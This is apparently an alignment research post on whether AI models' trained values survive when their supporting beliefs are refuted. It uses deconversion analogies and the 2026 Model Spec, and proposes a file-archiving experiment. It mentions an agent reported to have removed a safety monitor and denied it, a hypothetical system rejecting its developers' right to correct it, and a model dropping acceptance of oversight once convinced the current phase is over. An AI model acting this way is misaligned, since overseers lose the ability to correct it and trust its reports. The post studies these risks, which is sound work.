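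The model's behavior may also not depend on its reasons at all. Training could teach it how to act and, separately, what to write when someone asks why. Refuting a reason would then change its explanations but not its behavior. The hypothesis would be wrong if a value taught with one reason survived the loss of that reason just as well as a value taught with several.

### Joining a new community

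In Hong Kong, people's values changed more distinctively when they became Christians than when they stopped, perhaps because a congregation teaches values and most people who left had no similar group to teach them new ones. This suggests that refuting a model's old belief will change its values less than training it on text in which a new community practices and praises different values.

*Alignment is social*, a 2025 conference abstract, gives a reason to take the company of others seriously. It criticizes AI developers for treating alignment as a matter of individual preferences, and argues that human societies have always had their own alignment problem, which is how to get self-interested people to act in ways that benefit others.

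But an AI model doesn't join a community as a convert does. A convert sees the same people every week, wants their approval and remembers what they said. A model's network normally stays fixed while people use it, so it carries nothing from one conversation to the next unless developers give it a memory or train it on the transcripts. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, also point out that social norms and institutions do not constrain current AI systems. The models that changed their priorities in a new harness did so without any change to their networks, so a model may adopt the values of one setting and drop them as soon as it is in another.

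Researchers could test the hypothesis by training two copies of a model on equal amounts of text. One copy's text would present evidence against an old belief, and the other's would describe a community with different values but the same beliefs. If the first copy's values changed more, the hypothesis would be wrong. The texts would need careful writing, because a scornful refutation could also teach the model the values of its apparent author.

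### When a value overturns a worldview

Phelps-Roper's compassion helped end her belief in Westboro's God. This doesn't seem to be how people usually leave a religion, since the Hong Kong Christians who left their faith had put less weight on benevolence than other Christians. An AI model with a strong value might similarly reject a new picture of the world that conflicts with that value.

Suppose a developer trains the booking system on documents in which "consent" has come to mean any valid approval message. If the system cares whether people control their own belongings, it might object that Maria never agreed to sell her piano. Most developers would welcome that objection, but they would be less happy if the same system decided that they had no right to correct it.

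Phelps-Roper's case also raises a difficulty for Byrnes, because nearly everyone whose approval she had grown up wanting thought she should thank God for the famine in Somalia. He could answer that she had also come to want the approval of outsiders such as Abitbol. He also describes a separate Sympathy Reward, which he links to compassion. If people have such a reward, it gave Phelps-Roper a source of moral feeling that her church could suppress but not rewrite. A language model may have nothing comparable. Its developers can change its beliefs and values in the same round of training, and the documents that teach it a new belief may also weaken the value that would have led it to resist that belief.

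Old knowledge can make a model resist a new belief. The model with the false law of gravity, for example, identified the law as false when asked to criticize it. To test whether values can also make a model resist, researchers could implant two equally implausible claims, only one of which conflicts with something the model values. If the model accepted both equally readily, its values would not be making it resist. If it accepted only the claim that didn't conflict, that would support the idea that values can have this effect. But such resistance could also protect false beliefs, as it does when people cling to them because they dislike the alternative.

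### The time in between

For some of the Swedish former members of high-control groups, the "in-between time", when they had no working worldview, was dangerous. By analogy, an AI model might be less predictable and easier to manipulate while its concepts are changing than before or afterwards.

Much of the danger for people came from fear, isolation and the loss of their families, and it is unclear whether anything similar could happen to an AI system. A person also has to keep living through the change, whereas developers can switch a system off until they have checked it, or go back to a saved copy.

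In another respect, the person is better off, because distress is a sign that something is wrong. With AI systems, the greater risk may be that nobody notices the change. The cleaning robot whose new model no longer contained a dog kept leaving the floor dirty for the dog's sake, and it showed no confusion that might have alerted its owner.

Developers also have to decide whether to keep correcting a system's desires while its concepts change. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes argues that both options are risky. If developers keep correcting the desires, the system may learn to do whatever earns good feedback, even when that defeats the purpose of the feedback. If they stop, its desires may depend on the order in which it learned things, and may extend to new concepts in ways nobody wanted.

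This hypothesis is easier to test on models than on people. Researchers can save copies of a model throughout training that changes its concepts, then give every copy the same dilemmas in different wordings to measure how consistent its choices are. They can also test how easily a bad argument changes its answers. If the copies from the middle of training were no less consistent and no more easily swayed than those from the beginning and end, the hypothesis would be wrong. Such a test would also separate the effects of losing a worldview from those of losing a family, which the interviews with former members couldn't do.

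### Teaching a model the reasons

Developers increasingly try to teach models the reasons behind rules. On October 29, 2026, for example, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and acting with care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

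In the piano example, a rule to get the user's approval doesn't settle whether the removals agent can approve the sale. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the Spec describes human agency as people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Maria can't choose whether to sell her piano if she doesn't know about the sale, so a system that understood the rule as protecting her agency would ask her first.

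The Spec also applies to the system that is 95% sure Maria would rather have the money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that tells the model not to treat its prediction of what a user might decide as a decision the user has made. The model may help people reconsider what they want, but it shouldn't decide for them. If it disagrees with the people who oversee it, it should tell them and still support their efforts to correct it or shut it down. OpenAI therefore wants a model to act on its values by objecting, but not by breaking away as Phelps-Roper did from her church.

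Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, complains that many of the Spec's new examples are too easy because several considerations all favor the same answer. This matters if a model is supposed to learn reasons from the examples, because the easy ones can't teach it which value should prevail when values conflict.

It is too early to tell how well the new approach works. OpenAI is exploring new training methods for the five values but has not published results, and it acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Spec. A week before the update, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The best evidence for teaching reasons comes from Anthropic, where training Claude on ethical advice that included explanations improved its behavior in situations quite unlike the training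 data.

Reasons can also make a value more fragile. Phelps-Roper stopped carrying one of Westboro's signs after Abitbol refuted the reasoning behind it, but she kept carrying others his argument didn't apply to. In her case this was fortunate, but a good value that rests on a single reason can be fragile in the same way.

Some reasons that developers give their models depend on facts that could change. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine appropriate human oversight "during the current phase of development". This time limit is sensible, because the right amount of oversight probably depends on how well people understand AI systems. But if Claude accepted oversight only because of the current phase, it would have no reason to continue once someone convinced it that the phase was over.

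A developer could choose reasons that are harder to refute. For example, "Maria should control her own belongings" is not a factual claim, so no discovery about AI agents could directly show it to be false. A developer could also teach several independent reasons for the same value. But these precautions are not always desirable, because they would also make a mistaken value harder to correct. If a model avoids recommending a drug because it is dangerous, the model should change its mind when trials show that the drug is safe.

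### A proposed experiment

Existing experiments that implant beliefs provide most of the tools needed to test whether several reasons protect a value better than one. The design below is only a suggestion.

Researchers would teach copies of a language model a mild value that it doesn't already hold strongly. For example, when it tidies files for an invented company, it should archive old ones instead of deleting them, although archiving costs a small fee. Every copy would see the same examples of archiving, but the accompanying documents would differ between four groups:

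- No reasons: documents on unrelated subjects.
- One reason: documents explaining that the company's staff often need deleted files later.
- One reason, less text: a third as many of those documents, with unrelated ones making up the difference.
- Three reasons: equal numbers of documents on the need for deleted files, on auditors who use old files to catch fraud, and on employees who are upset when their work disappears.

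The group with less text is necessary because the three-reason group gets only a third as much text about staff needing deleted files. Without that comparison, a difference between one reason and three could come from how thoroughly the models learned that reason rather than from the number of reasons.

Next, some copies from every group would train on documents with convincing evidence that staff almost never need deleted files, such as a five-year count of requests. Some three-reason copies would instead get evidence against all three reasons. Control copies would train on similar documents about something irrelevant. None of the documents would mention what to do with old files, since that could teach the new behavior directly. An invented company is useful because the model has no earlier knowledge of it and so doesn't have to assert things it knows to be false. In *Knowingly Wrong*,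 asserting known falsehoods made models misbehave.

The main measure would be how often each copy archives files when it works as an agent, at several levels of the fee. Researchers would also ask the copies what they value, because models' answers can differ from their choices, and check that the evidence had changed the relevant belief equally in every group. The share of the value that remains is

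share remaining = (A − O) / (C − O)

where A is the archiving rate after the evidence, C is the rate among control copies from the same group, and O is the rate in the original model. If the original model archives files in 20% of tasks, control copies in 80%, and copies that have read the evidence in 35%, then 25% of the value remains (15/60).

The table shows how much of the behavior should remain under three hypotheses. "Independent supports" means each reason contributes separately. "Habit" means the learned behavior doesn't depend on the reasons. "General distrust" means a model that finds one reason false also discounts the others.

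| Hypothesis | No reasons | One reason, either amount of text | Three reasons, one refuted | Three reasons, all refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent supports | Nearly all | Little | Most | Little |
| Habit | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| General distrust | Nearly all | Little | Little | Little |

The experiment could also test whether learning the reasons for a value helps copies apply it to new cases. Before any copy reads the evidence, researchers would give all of them unfamiliar tasks, such as clearing out photographs or chat logs. If reasons help, copies that learned them should preserve more of this material than copies that learned only from examples.

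Researchers should train several copies of the model for every condition, because two copies can differ by chance even when they learn from the same data. Thousands of answers from a single copy wouldn't reveal this. Researchers should also repeat the experiment for each of the other reasons, teaching it alone and later refuting it, in case the first reason, that staff need the deleted files, is unusually strong or weak.

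A harder version would remove a category instead of a fact. The new documents could describe software taking over all the company's work, so that employees no longer make files. The concern for employees who lose their files would then apply to nobody, much as someone who stops believing no longer has a God to obey. Researchers could see whether the model drops that reason, transfers it to the software, or keeps archiving files for employees who no longer exist.
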